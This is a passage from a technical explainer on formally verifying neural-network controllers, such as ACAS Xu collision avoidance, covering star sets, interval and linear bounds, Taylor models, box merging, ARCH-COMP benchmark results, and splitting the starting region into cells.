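Exact computation is also possible if the set of inputs has flat sides. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, use *star sets*. A star set has a centre c, vectors v₁, …, vₘ and linear constraints on the numbers b₁, …, bₘ. It contains every point

c + b₁v₁ + … + bₘvₘ

whose numbers satisfy the constraints. Some papers call the same object an AH-polytope. A linear layer changes only the centre and the vectors. If a ReLU node's input can have either sign, the method makes two copies of the set. It adds the constraint z ≥ 0 to one, which passes through unchanged, and z ≤ 0 to the other, where the node's output becomes zero.

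The part of the starting region with gaps from 20 to 22 and closing speeds from 9 to 10 is a star set with centre (21, 9.5) and vectors (1, 0) and (0, 0.5), each multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. The rear car brakes from all these states, so the set does not need to be split. After one second the centre is (14.15, 4.2) and the vectors are (0.9, 0.2) and (−0.25, 0). The smallest gap is 14.15 − 0.9 − 0.25 = 13, which is again exact. The whole starting region does need to be split, along the line w = 0.2p where braking begins. It becomes two four-sided pieces after one second and three pieces after two.

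*Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) describes the choice between such methods as a trade-off between computing time and tightness. Intervals suit very small sets, or a quick first pass over many sets. Linear bounds take longer to compute but are usually much tighter, and they also work for smooth activation functions such as tanh. They loosen as the input set grows, because more nodes can have inputs of either sign. Semidefinite programming, a slower kind of optimisation, can give even tighter bounds. Exact sets suit small input sets for which most nodes' inputs have a fixed sign, since each remaining node can double the number of pieces.

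### How the error grows from second to second

A smaller starting set makes interval bounds tighter but may only delay the failure. For gaps from 20 to 22 and closing speeds from 9 to 10, the braking lies between 4.6 and 6, and interval arithmetic gives a next gap of at least 20 − 10 + 2.3 = 12.3. It gives a next closing speed between 9 − 6 = 3 and 10 − 4.6 = 5.4. The true range is 4 to 4.4, because the braking is w − 0.2p and subtracting it from w leaves 0.2p. Interval arithmetic subtracts the two ranges as if braking and speed were unrelated, so the range it gives is six times as wide as the true one.

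The excess then enters the next calculation. The lower bound on the gap is 6.9 after two seconds, 1.5 after three, and −3.9 after four, so the proof fails.

Linear bounds also lose information if the result is enclosed in a box after each second. For the whole starting region, the box after one second has gaps from 13 upwards and closing speeds up to 8. It contains the state (13, 8), which the cars can never reach, because the gap of 13 comes from a start at 20 metres, after which the closing speed is 4. A closing speed of 8 comes only from a start at 40 metres. From this box, the next bound is 0.9 × 13 − 0.5 × 8 = 7.7 instead of 9.7.

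The alternative is to keep everything as an expression in the original p and w. Applying the same lower line in both seconds gives

gap after two seconds ≥ 0.71p − 0.45w,

which is at least 14.2 − 4.5 = 9.7, the true minimum. The table compares the lower bounds on the gap, in metres. The smaller set in the fourth column is the one with gaps from 20 to 22 and closing speeds from 9 to 10. It has the same true minima as the whole region, because both contain the worst start, (20, 10).

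| Seconds | True minimum | Intervals, whole region | Intervals, smaller set | Linear bounds, new box each second | Linear bounds in the original p and w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 10 | 12.3 | 13 | 13 |
| 2 | 9.7 | 0 | 6.9 | 7.7 | 9.7 |
| 3 | 7.43 | fails | 1.5 | 2.93 | 7.43 |
| 4 | 5.72 | fails | −3.9 | −1.36 | 5.72 |

The last column is exact because the chosen line happens to touch the ReLU graph at the state that produces the smallest gap. In a network with hundreds of nodes, many of the lines will be inexact at the worst state, and their errors add up even if the method never forms a box. But the main source of error in the other columns is general. The calculation discards how the variables depend on each other, and each second it starts from a set that already contains impossible states.

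### Bounding the motion

The proof needs two bounds on the motion, one for the whole control period and one for its end. *Validated integration* computes both from the differential equation, even when nobody can solve it exactly. Clavière and colleagues use a standard two-stage version.

The first stage is to guess a box B and check that no trajectory can leave it during one period. TheSguess passes if moving from any point in the initial box, for up to one period and at any rate of change that occurs in B, always leads to a point in B. For the two cars, with gaps from 20 to 22 metres, closing speeds from 9 to 10 and braking between 4.6 and 6, one guess for B is gaps from 10 to 22 and closing speeds from 3 to 10. Over the one-second period, the closing speed falls by at most 6, so it stays at or above 9 − 6 = 3. The gap shrinks by at most 10 metres, so it stays at or above 20 − 10 = 10. The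 guess passes, so the gap is at least 10 metres throughout the second.

The second stage computes a tighter box for the end of the period. It applies an ordinary numerical integration formula to ranges instead of single numbers, then adds a bound on the formula's error, calculated from how the motion can behave inside B. For the cars, this produces the range given earlier, 12.3 to 16 metres.

Dividing the control period into shorter steps tightens the bound for the time between its start and end. With two half-second steps, the lower bound on the gap during the one-second period rises from 10 to about 11.7. Clavière and colleagues use ten steps per control period. More steps take longer to compute, and they do not remove the error from describing each set by a box.

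*Taylor models* reduce that error. A Taylor model describes the state at time t by a polynomial in the starting values and t, plus a small interval that contains whatever the polynomial leaves out. When the rear car brakes throughout the second, the gap is

p(t) = p₀ − w₀t + (w₀ − 0.2p₀)t²/2,

where p₀ and w₀ are the starting values. The leftover interval is zero in this case. At t = 1 the polynomial is 0.9p₀ − 0.5w₀, and the gap lies between 13 and 15.3 metres instead of 12.3 and 16.

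When motion is curved, the error left by a linear approximation grows quickly with the size of the set. An intruder flying at 600 feet per second, with its heading off by an angle ψ, moves 600 sin ψ feet sideways in a second. Replacing sin ψ with ψ causes an error of at most 100ψ³ feet. This bound is about 0.00001 feet if the heading is known to within 0.005 radians, but 12.5 feet if it is known only to within 0.5 radians.

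A higher-degree polynomial leaves less out but has many more coefficients. In 12 variables, a polynomial of degree 1 has 13 coefficients, one of degree 3 has 455 and one of degree 5 has 6,188. JuliaReach, a tool based on Taylor models, limits the number of coefficients by using different degrees for time and the starting state. In the 2026 benchmark runs described below, its polynomials had degree 3 or 5 in time but only degree 1 in the starting state.

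Neither technique is necessary when the physics is linear. While an advisory stays the same, multiplying the aircraft's positions and velocities by a fixed matrix gives their values one second later. Sheikhi and Bak point out that efficient methods for linear systems therefore apply. Converting the positions and velocities to the network's inputs is still a source of error.

Validated integration with boxes is a reasonable choice for non-linear physics if the sets are small and there are few control periods. Taylor models are worth the extra computation if the sets are larger or the dependence on the starting state has to be tracked over many periods. Both techniques are established, and tool developers compare their implementations every year at the ARCH workshop. According to the *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026), six tools took part in the non-linear dynamics category, including JuliaReach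 and DynIbex, the tool that Clavière and colleagues used.

### When one set can lead to several advisories

If a set of encounters crosses one of ACAS Xu's switching boundaries, the aircraft turns left in some of them and flies straight in others, and no single box describes both well. The procedure therefore follows every possible advisory separately. Each box can lead to up to five new boxes every second, so in the worst case one starting box becomes 5²⁰ (about 95 trillion) boxes after 20 seconds.

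Loose bounds on the network's scores add branches that no real encounter follows. Suppose the controller picks the advisory with the lowest score, and the score for "weak right" is always exactly one more than the score for "weak left". The controller then never picks "weak right". But if the analysis bounds each score separately, with "weak left" between 0 and 6 and "weak right" between 1 and 7, the ranges overlap and it has to consider both advisories. Bounding the difference between the two scores rules out "weak right".

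Recording which advisories belong to which set also limits the number of sets. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues give an example in which every set allows two advisories at each step. After ten steps, the program has 512 sets if it keeps this record, but 781,250 if it lists the possible sets and advisories separately, because it then has to combine every set with all five advisories.

The number of boxes still doubles at every step. To stop this growth, Clavière and colleagues merge boxes whenever their number exceeds a chosen limit. They take the two boxes with the same advisory whose centres are closest, replace them with the smallest box that contains both, and repeat until the limit is met. The computing time then grows in proportion to the horizon instead of exponentially. Boxes with different advisories can't be merged, and there are five advisories, so the limit must be at least five,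 the value they used.

Merging boxes can make a proof fail that would otherwise succeed. Suppose the ownship passes to the left of the intruder in one group of encounters and to the right in another, and both groups now receive "clear of conflict". The box around each group may be well away from the collision circle, but the smallest box containing both also covers the space between them, where the aircraft collide. A higher limit on the number of boxes delays such merges but requires more network and motion calculations every second.

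### Ten closed-loop encounters for ACAS Xu

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues defined ten closed-loop test cases for the five ACAS Xu networks that handle aircraft at the same altitude. Each case fixes both speeds, both headings and the intruder's position. The ownship may start anywhere in a strip 10,000 feet wide and 400 feet long, so only its two position coordinates vary.

| Encounter | Distance (ft) | Ownship speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) |
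|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder level on the left | 43,736 | 954.6 | 1,050 |
| Intruder catching up from behind | 43,736 | 462.6 | 900 |
| Intruder gaining from behind right | 43,736 | 100 | 200 |
| Intruder gaining from behind left | 43,736 | 204.9 | 600 |
| Closing, intruder ahead left | 43,736 | 362.3 | 300 |
| Intruder level on the right | 43,736 | 609.3 | 750 |
| Intruder ahead right, near-equal speeds | 87,472 | 1,145.9 | 1,145 |
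| Closing, intruder ahead right | 43,736 | 636.2 | 450 |
| Ownship catching up from behind | 43,736 | 497.4 | 60 |
| Head-on | 120,000 | 600 | 600 |

The cases are meant to be collision courses. If neither aircraft turns, the listed speeds and headings lead to a collision from the centre of the strip in nine cases, after 100 seconds in eight of them and after more than seven minutes in the other. In the third case in the table, the listed values give a miss of about 4,500 feet. Only one case is head-on, because air traffic rules normally put aircraft flying in opposite directions at different altitudes.

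Two tools analysed all ten cases, and both reported that the ownship stays safe from every starting position in the strip. NNV uses star sets for the networks and calls the tool CORA to bound the motion. NNV avoids the square root and arctangent by treating the distance and the two angles as extra state variables with their own differential equations, which raises the number of state variables from six to nine. It averaged about 39 hours per case.

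The other tool, nnenum, took 172 seconds on average. It first over-approximates the network's output to check whether more than one advisory is possible, and makes an exact split of the set only if necessary. With NNV, someone has to divide the starting strip in advance. The same computer could have run roughly 520,000 simulations in the time nnenum needed for one case, but they would not have covered the whole strip.

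The speed comes partly from how nnenum handles the motion. It simulates trajectories from within each set and fits a linear approximation to them. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues don't describe a bound on the approximation's error, and without one the computed set could omit some reachable states. They also present nnenum's sets only at the control steps, which are two seconds apart in this benchmark. In the head-on case, the aircraft initially get 2,400 feet closer between steps, more than twice the width of the collision circle. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report that the aircraft stay much farther apart than the required 500 feet, so neither gap necessarily means that a collision was missed, but NNV's result is stronger evidence of safety.

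The two tools also computed different trajectories in some cases. Over 1,000 random simulations per case, they gave nearly identical ownship positions in eight cases. When the intruder catches up from behind, the positions differed by 243 feet on average in one coordinate, and by as much as 1,100 feet. In the head-on case, the average difference was 72 feet. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues suspect the cause is small numerical differences in how the tools compute the motion. Near a switching boundary, such a difference can change the advisory, which then changes the rest of the trajectory.

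Their paper contrasts these complete results with those of Clavière and colleagues, who proved only about 75% of the starting states safe when the intruder approached from ahead on the left or right. But the tasks are very different. Clavière and colleagues let the intruder's heading vary over half a circle, start the aircraft only 8,000 feet apart and delay each advisory by a second. The complete results assume a fixed heading and at least 43,736 feet between the aircraft, so the controller has far more time and the sets spread far less.

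### What current tools can verify

ARCH also runs an annual comparison for closed loops with neural-network controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of four tools on 12 benchmarks, all run on the same hardware. The table shows the times in seconds for three of the tools on some of the harder tasks and on an easy one for comparison. "No proof" means the tool tried but could neither prove the claim nor find a counterexample, and a dash means the report gives no result.

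| Task | State variables | Starting set | Horizon | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | gap 79 to 100, each speed within 0.2 | 5 s | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 0.2 by 0.2 in position | 6 s | 412 | 135 | no proof |
| Same robot, robust training | 4 | same | 6 s | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | each variable within 0.3 | 1 s | no proof | 67 | 825 |
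| Quadrotor reaching a height | 12 | six variables within 0.8, the rest fixed | 5 s | 33 | 3,466 | no proof |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 36 by 36 in position, each velocity within 0.56 | 40 s | no proof | – | no proof |

CROWN-Reach combines CROWN-type linear bounds with Taylor models. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, sets whose points are polynomials in a few shared parameters, so they can be curved and represent how variables depend on each other. No tool is best on every problem. On the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach had to divide the starting set into 1,024 parts and took about 100 times as long as CORA, but it succeeded on the double pendulum and CORA did not.

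A tool that fails on the full starting set may succeed on a much smaller one. JuliaReach proved the quadrotor claim after each of the six ranges was cut from ±0.4 to ±0.004, which left a trillionth of the original volume. On CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole, CORA succeeded after each of four ranges was cut to 40% of its width, which left about 2.6% of the volume. The CartPole controller acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, so the calculation must cover 500 control steps. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that this high frequency loosens the bounds.

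They attribute the failures on spacecraft docking to the safety condition, a nonlinear speed limit that rises with distance from the target. The starting set also leaves little room for error. In its most critical corner, the spacecraft starts at a speed of 0.396 when the limit is 0.403, so an over-approximation that is 2% too large fails immediately. JuliaReach proved the claim once the range of starting velocities was halved. CORA's problem was instead that its computed sets grew out of control over the 40 seconds, although the simulated trajectories looked stable.

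The two robot controllers differ only in how they were trained. The robust one was trained on sets of states instead of single points, and CORA verified it in less than a hundredth of the time it needed for the other. Training a controller that is easy to verify may therefore take less work than improving the verification method.

The benchmark most similar to ACAS Xu is VerticalCAS, which tells an aircraft to climb or descend and switches between nine networks and nine advisories. The intruder starts 129 to 133 feet below, and the aircraft must stay safe for ten seconds. The pilot may respond to most advisories with any of three accelerations, and safety is supposed to hold for all of them. So that tools need not follow every combination, the organisers let them assume that the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, or always the one that brings the aircraft closer together. Under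 either assumption, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved safety for an initial descent rate of 19.5 and found violations for 25.5 and 28.5. For 22.5, the outcome depended on the assumption. These runs took less than half a second, but they do not prove safety for every choice the pilot could make. Even always moving closer may not be the most dangerous choice, because it may trigger a stronger advisory later.

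The fourth tool, immrax, assumes that the controller acts continuously instead of at intervals. Under this assumption, it found a violation in a single-pendulum task that the other three had verified with periodic control. Both results can be correct because they concern different closed-loop systems.

*ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) reported that some tools were up to ten times faster than a year earlier. Progress on these tasks has since slowed. The 2026 tools settled essentially the same cases as in 2025, and the main improvement was a faster JuliaReach, which took 14 minutes instead of 40 on the double pendulum, for example. The five tools in Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, included NNV as the representative of star sets, but NNV did not take part in 2026.

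The controllers in the 2026 comparison have at most a thousand nodes and five hidden layers, so a single ACAS Xu network, with 300 nodes in six layers, is not unusually large for these tools. The starting region is the greater difficulty, because most of the benchmark sets are narrow, while a claim about ACAS Xu has to cover every direction, a wide range of headings and, in its full form, speeds from near standstill to 1,200 feet per second.

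## Dividing the starting region into cells and splitting the ones that fail

Bounds on a small set of states are usually much tighter than bounds on a large one, so most tools divide a large starting region into *cells*, usually boxes, and analyse each cell separately. If finitely many cells together contain the whole region, and a sound method proves for each cell that none of its states leads to a collision within the horizon, then the proofs together cover all of the region's infinitely many states.

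The cells together cover every state in the starting region, including those that a grid of test runs would miss between its points. Cells may overlap or extend beyond the region, so boxes can cover a region with a curved edge. Even a narrow gap between two cells would invalidate the proof, because the starting states in the gap would be unchecked.

Each cell also needs a proof that holds with certainty. *Assured Collision Avoidance for Learned Controllers*, by Puthumanaillam, Vora and colleagues, analysed two ACAS Xu encounters with a tool that learns from simulations how quickly nearby trajectories separate, so its reachable sets are correct only with high probability. That may be acceptable for one set, but the risk of error adds up over many cells. If each of 200,000 cells had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a wrong result, 200 results would be wrong on average. The paper's starting region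 was also only a 2,000-foot line of ownship positions, with everything else fixed. In one encounter no reachable set crossed the intruder's path, and in the other about half did. A crossing does not prove a collision, because the two aircraft may reach the same point at different times.

### The procedure

1. Cover the starting region with an initial grid of cells.
2. For each cell, bound the reachable set up to the horizon, for example by alternating CROWN bounds for the network with Taylor models for the motion, as in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026).
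3. If the computed set does not touch the unsafe set, record the cell as safe.
4. Otherwise split the cell into smaller cells and return to step 2 with each of them. This is *refinement*.
5. Stop when no cells are left, or at a limit on computing time or on the number of successive splits (the *depth*).

In the two-car example, interval arithmetic over the whole starting region could not rule out a collision after two seconds, because its lower bound on the gap was zero. Halving the ranges of both the gap and the closing speed divides the region into four cells.

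| Starting gap (m) | Closing speed (m/s) | Lower bound on the gap after 2 s (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 30 | 0 to 5 | 10 |
| 30 to 40 | 0 to 5 | 20 |
| 30 to 40 | 5 to 10 | 10 |
| 20 to 30 | 5 to 10 | 0 |

Only the last cell fails. Halving both of its ranges again gives four smaller cells with lower bounds of 3.75, 5, 7.25 and 10 metres, which completes the proof for two seconds. The proof took nine runs, including the failed attempt on the whole region, and ended with seven cells. A uniform grid of cells the size of the smallest ones would have needed 16.

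Starting with cells that are too large wastes few runs. If every split produces eight parts, at most one larger cell fails for every seven cells in the final division. Starting with cells that are too small is worse, because the extra runs are spread over the whole region, including parts where a few large cells would have been enough.

The cells are independent of each other, so any number of processors can work on them at once.

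### The proved share

If the procedure reaches its limit before every cell is safe, the *proved share* measures how far it got. Clavière and colleagues split each failed cell into eight, by halving three ranges, and calculate the share as

c = (100 / K₀) · (n₀ + n₁/8 + n₂/8²).

Here K₀ is the number of cells in the initial grid, and n₀, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of cells that the method proved safe after zero, one and two splits. A cell from one split counts as an eighth of an original cell, and a cell from two splits counts as a sixty-fourth.

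Suppose the initial grid has 100 cells and the method proves 80 of them safe. It splits the other 20 into 160 smaller cells and proves 96 of those safe. It then splits the remaining 64 into 512 and proves 256 of those safe.

| Depth | Runs | Cells proved safe | Weight of each | Added to the share | Runs per percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80 | 1 | 80% | 1.25 |
| 1 | 160 | 96 | 1/8 | 12% | about 13 |
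| 2 | 512 | 256 | 1/64 | 4% | 128 |

The proved share is 80 + 12 + 4 = 96%. Counting cells without weighting them by size would give 432 out of 688, or 63%, because small cells that failed would count as much as large ones that succeeded.

The last column shows how quickly extra computing time becomes less useful. A third round of splitting would take 2,048 runs and, if half of them again succeeded, would add two percentage points. With a fixed time limit, it therefore makes sense to check all the larger cells before the smaller ones.

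### Where to cut

Everett treats the choice of cuts and the calculation for one cell as separate modules, so any way of cutting can be combined with any way of bounding. The simplest way to cut is a uniform grid. Everett and colleagues measured its effect on a system with the same physics as the two cars. The controller, a network with ten nodes in two layers, sets an acceleration once a second, and the analysis covered five steps. They compared their linear bounds with an earlier method based on semidefinite programming, each with and without a grid of 16 cells.

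| Bounds | Cells | Time (s) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 0.63 | 848 |
| Linear | 16 | 9.87 | 19.87 |
| Semidefinite | 1 | 20.31 | 206 |
| Semidefinite | 16 | 347.14 | 19.35 |

The error is the area of the computed set divided by the area of the smallest box around the simulated states, minus one, so an error of 848 means that the computed set had 849 times the area of the box. Using 16 cells took about 16 times as long and reduced the error of the linear bounds by a factor of 43. Linear bounds on 16 cells were tighter than semidefinite bounds on the undivided set and took half the time. Only the linear bounds on the undivided set failed to prove that the system avoids one region and ends in another. The faster implementation in Everett's tutorial computed the linear bounds for 16 cells in 0.263 seconds.

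A uniform grid cuts every axis equally, even though some axes usually matter more than others. In the two-car example, if we halve each failing cell along the closing-speed axis only, the proof for two seconds takes seven runs instead of nine. It ends with four cells, each covering the full range of gaps, with closing speeds from 0 to 5, 5 to 7.5, 7.5 to 8.75 and 8.75 to 10. Cutting only the gap never works, because every cell still includes all closing speeds from 0 to 10, and therefore some states in which the rear car does not brake. Interval arithmetic combines that lack of braking with the top speed of 10, so the lower bound from a gap of 20 metres is still 20 − 10 − 10 = 0.

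Clavière and colleagues halve the range of every variable. As future work, they suggest finding the variable with the most influence and cutting only that one. Everett mentions methods for single evaluations of a network. Some use gradients to choose which cells to split, and one chooses the axis by "shadow prices", which measure how much a bound would improve if a constraint changed slightly. A cruder option is to try a cut along every axis and keep the best one. With five axes, splitting one cell in two this way takes ten runs, two for each axis.

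*Simulation-guided* splitting uses test runs to decide where tighter bounds are needed. As Everett describes it for a network's outputs, the algorithm runs the network on random inputs and draws a box around the results. It then bounds the outputs of the whole input set. If these bounds extend beyond the simulated box, it halves the set and bounds each half. It stops refining a cell once the cell's bounds lie inside the simulated box, since tightening them could not shrink the overall bounds.

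In the two-car example, simulations would show gaps of 13 to 40 metres after one second. The interval bounds for the four cells in the first table are 15 to 30.5, 25 to 40, 20 to 37 and 10 to 28 metres. Only the last range extends beyond the simulated one, so the algorithm would split only that cell. The simulations affect only the order and number of cuts. If they miss an extreme state, the algorithm may split cells unnecessarily, but the final set still contains every possible result.

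The original version picks the next cell on its list. A greedy version, which Everett and colleagues later adapted to closed loops, picks the cell whose bounds extend furthest outside the simulated box. This gives tighter bounds for the same amount of computation. Both versions aim for the tightest possible reachable set, which is more than a safety proof needs. If a cell's reachable set is loose but clearly separate from the unsafe set, splitting the cell further wastes computation.

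In 2021 Everett and colleagues still listed the best way to divide the starting set of a closed loop as an open question.

### Cutting during the run

The methods so far cut the starting region and then follow each cell to the horizon, but a box may grow quickly only near the end. The algorithm in *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2023) can cut boxes at any control step. At the start of a step, it calculates the motion for a small part of the control period, measures how much the box has grown, and extrapolates to the end of the period. If a box grows by 2% in the first tenth of the period, the estimated growth over the whole period is 1.02¹⁰ − 1, or about 22%. If the estimated box is wider than a chosen limit, the algorithm goes back to the start of the step and halves the box along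 every axis.

Bounding the network is usually the slowest part of the calculation, so the algorithm also saves time by doing it only for the larger boxes. The smaller boxes can reuse those linear bounds, because bounds that hold over a whole box also hold over its parts.

Harapanahalli and colleagues tested the method on a model vehicle with four state variables and a network with two layers of 100 nodes. They allowed two rounds of cuts, each splitting a box into 16, and followed the vehicle for 1.25 seconds.

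| When the cuts happen | Boxes with their own network bounds | Time (s) | Volume of final set |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at the start | larger boxes only | 1.85 | 1.99 |
| During the run | larger boxes only | 1.58 | 1.69 |
| All at the start | all boxes | 4.27 | 0.80 |
| During the run | all boxes | 3.33 | 0.79 |

Cutting during the run saved 14% of the time in one comparison and 22% in the other, and made the final set slightly or moderately smaller. Recalculating the network bounds for every box affected the volume much more, but more than doubled the time. On Everett and colleagues' two-variable system, Harapanahalli and colleagues report 33% better accuracy than the best earlier ways of dividing the set, in a quarter of the time.

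They also derive a limit on how fast the error can grow, for a controller that acts continuously. After time t, the distance from a true state to the edges of its box is at most

e^(ct) · (initial distance) + a term for the error in the network bounds + a term for disturbances.

The number c measures how fast nearby states spread apart, and is negative if they come together. The other two terms also grow with e^(ct) when c is positive. Smaller starting cells reduce the first term directly and usually reduce the second, because network bounds are tighter on small sets. If c is 0.1 per second and the first term dominates, halving the width of a cell lets the calculation run for another 6.9 seconds before the box reaches the same size. In five dimensions, halving every width multiplies the number of cells by 32, so each additional 6.9 seconds takes 32 times as much computation.

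Cutting the reachable set at a later step can't remove impossible states that earlier steps added. The box around the two cars' reachable set after one second contains the impossible state (13, 8), and however the box is cut, at least one piece still contains that state. No division at this stage can therefore prove a gap above 7.7 metres for the next second, even though the true minimum is 9.7. Cutting the starting region instead can bring the bound as close to 9.7 as we like. If a piece from a later cut fails, the whole starting cell also counts as unproved, because the piece does not correspond to any particular part of that cell.

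In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) reduce this problem by treating all the time steps as one large calculation and keeping linear relationships between the variables from step to step. Their algorithm, CLIPPER, can split the starting box, the range of a state variable at any later step, or the input range of a ReLU node at any step. Each case is the set of all trajectories that satisfy certain limits. Splitting one of these ranges gives two cases that together contain every trajectory in the original case, so the covering argument works for trajectories as it does for starting states.

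A cut at a ReLU node separates the states in which the rear car brakes from those in which it does not. If it does not brake, the next gap is p − w. Over the whole starting region, the smallest value of this expression is 20 − 10 = 10. But the state (20, 10) does not belong to this case, because the rear car brakes there. Ordinary linear bounds do not use that information. An extension called β-CROWN includes it by adding a multiple of the case's condition, w − 0.2p ≤ 0, to the expression:

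p − w ≥ p − w + β(w − 0.2p) for any β ≥ 0.

With β = 1, the right-hand side is 0.8p, so the next gap is at least 16 metres.

Akinwande and colleagues process many cases in parallel on graphics processors and report significant improvements over existing tools. They check for unsafe states only at discrete time steps.

### 198,764 cells for ACAS Xu

The study by Clavière and colleagues is the clearest example of refinement on a full encounter geometry. Both aircraft keep fixed speeds, and the intruder can enter an 8,000-foot circle around the ownship from any direction. The horizon is 20 seconds.

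The proof divides the circle of the intruder's starting positions into 629 arcs of 80 feet and, for each arc, divides the half-circle of inward headings into 316 ranges of 0.01 radians. This gives 629 × 316 = 198,764 cells. Each cell is a box in five variables, which are the intruder's two position coordinates, its heading and the speeds of the two aircraft. Both speeds are fixed, so the box has zero width in those variables. A single box could not cover all the starting states, because any box that contains the whole circle also contains its centre, where the aircraft collide.

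If the analysis of a cell failed, they halved the ranges of both position coordinates and the heading, which gave eight smaller cells. They repeated this at most once more, so one original cell could become up to 64 cells, each a quarter as wide in all three dimensions. The calculation took about 12 days on a computer with two 12-core processors and proved safety for 90.3% of the starting states.

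The remaining 9.7% corresponds to about 1.2 million cells at the smallest size, all of which failed. That is six times the number of cells in the initial grid.

The proved share was lowest, at around 75%, when the intruder approached from the front left or front right. It ranged from 85% to 100% for other directions, including straight ahead. The calculations for each 500-foot section of the circle took about 50,000 seconds in the hard areas and around 1,000 seconds or less elsewhere. Twenty slow sections, about a fifth of the circle, would account for nearly all of the 12 days.

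These cells are "not proved" because either the computed set touched the collision circle or the analysis could not show that the intruder leaves the 8,000-foot circle within 20 seconds. Some of the cells may contain real collisions. Others may be entirely safe but have reachable sets that are too loose to prove it, and in others the encounter may last longer than 20 seconds. The study did not search for collisions in the failed cells, so we can't tell from it how many there are of each kind.

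Clavière and colleagues take the result as a sign that intruders from the front left and front right are more dangerous than those directly ahead. That is plausible, but the method could produce the same pattern even if the encounters were equally dangerous. It keeps at most five boxes at each control step and merges the rest. If small differences in the starting state often change the advisory in these encounters, the method has to follow more branches and merge more boxes, which loosens its bounds. The results for left and right were roughly symmetrical, which Clavière and colleagues find reassuring because the problem itself is symmetrical.

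The 90.3% figure is also a share of boxes rather than of starting states. The starting positions lie on a circle, but the procedure encloses each arc in a box and then splits the box. At 45 degrees to the left or right, the arc runs almost along the box's diagonal, so two of the four quarters contain nearly all of it and the other two almost none. The formula gives all four the same weight. The true share of starting states could therefore be somewhat higher or lower, particularly in the areas where the proof was hardest.

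Knowing which cells failed is still useful. Clavière and colleagues suggest using the failed cells to choose additional training data or to decide when to switch to a back-up controller.

### Why more dimensions cost so much

Dividing each of n axes into m parts gives mⁿ cells, and halving a cell along every axis gives 2ⁿ parts. The starting region in the study is really only two-dimensional, because a position on the circle and a heading identify any state in it. If the two speeds also varied and the range of each were divided into 100 parts, the initial grid would have about two billion cells. At the same average time per cell, the calculation would take about 330 years on the same computer, or 12 days on 10,000 of them. Each failed cell would also split into 32 parts instead of eight, so two rounds of splitting could turn one cell into 1,024.

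Everett concludes that splitting works best for networks with few inputs, or with many inputs of which only a handful are uncertain. Cutting only the influential axes reduces the number of cells, but that number still grows exponentially with the number of axes that need cutting. The calculation for a single cell is less of an obstacle, since the same kinds of bounds work for image-recognition networks with far more inputs.

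### Why refinement stalls at the edge of the unsafe states

Refinement can never finish if some starting states lead to a collision, because a cell containing such a state can't be proved safe, however small the cell or tight the bounds. In the two-car example, the question is whether the cars collide within one second when the starting gap p is 5 to 6 metres and the closing speed w is 9 to 10. The rear car brakes from all these states, so the next gap is 0.9p − 0.5w, and the cars collide if w is at least 1.8p. About 28% of the region meets this condition. The table shows the results for uniform grids with exact bounds.

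| Cells | Proved safe | Every state collides | Mixed | Proved share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 25% |
| 16 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 50% |
| 64 | 40 | 12 | 12 | 62.5% |
| 256 | 172 | 60 | 24 | 67.2% |

The proved share approaches 72.2%, the true share of safe states, but never reaches it, because the cells along the boundary contain both safe and unsafe states. Each time the cell width halves, the number of these mixed cells doubles, so the total area they cover only halves. If every state in a cell leads to a collision, simulating from any one of them gives a counterexample.

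In n dimensions, the boundary between safe and unsafe starting states has n − 1 dimensions, so each halving of the cell width multiplies the number of mixed cells, which contain both kinds of state, by about 2ⁿ⁻¹. With five variables, halving the undecided share of the region produces about 16 times as many mixed cells. Splitting therefore needs a depth limit even with perfect bounds.

Refinement can also slow down when every starting state is safe. If the closest trajectory misses the collision circle by one foot, the cells around its starting state must be small enough to keep the total error below one foot. A finite number of cells is enough if the horizon is finite and the controller responds smoothly, but that number may be more than any computer can process.

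Splitting cells may not be enough to prove ACAS Xu safe. If a cell crosses a switching boundary and the procedure later merges the diverging trajectories into one box, the merging adds an error that does not shrink with the cell. Splitting reduces the share of the starting region affected, but the smaller cells that still cross the boundary can keep failing until the procedure tracks more boxes separately.

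## Searching a finite set of cells forwards or backwards from a collision

Splitting the starting region into ever smaller cells repeats a lot of work, because trajectories from thousands of starting cells pass through the same states and the tool has to bound the network's outputs there each time. A tool can instead divide the whole state space into cells, work out once what the controller can do in each, and search the resulting finite graph for a path to a collision.

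### Linking cells into a graph

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, first use a verification tool such as Reluplex to list every command that the network can give somewhere in each cell. They then search as follows:

1. Mark every cell that contains a possible starting state.
2. For each marked cell, and each command on its list, bound the states that the system can be in one control step later.
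3. Mark every cell that these bounds overlap, and drop the old marks.
4. Stop if one of the marked cells contains a collision. Otherwise return to step 2.

Every real trajectory stays inside the marked cells, because each cell's list includes every command that the network can give there.

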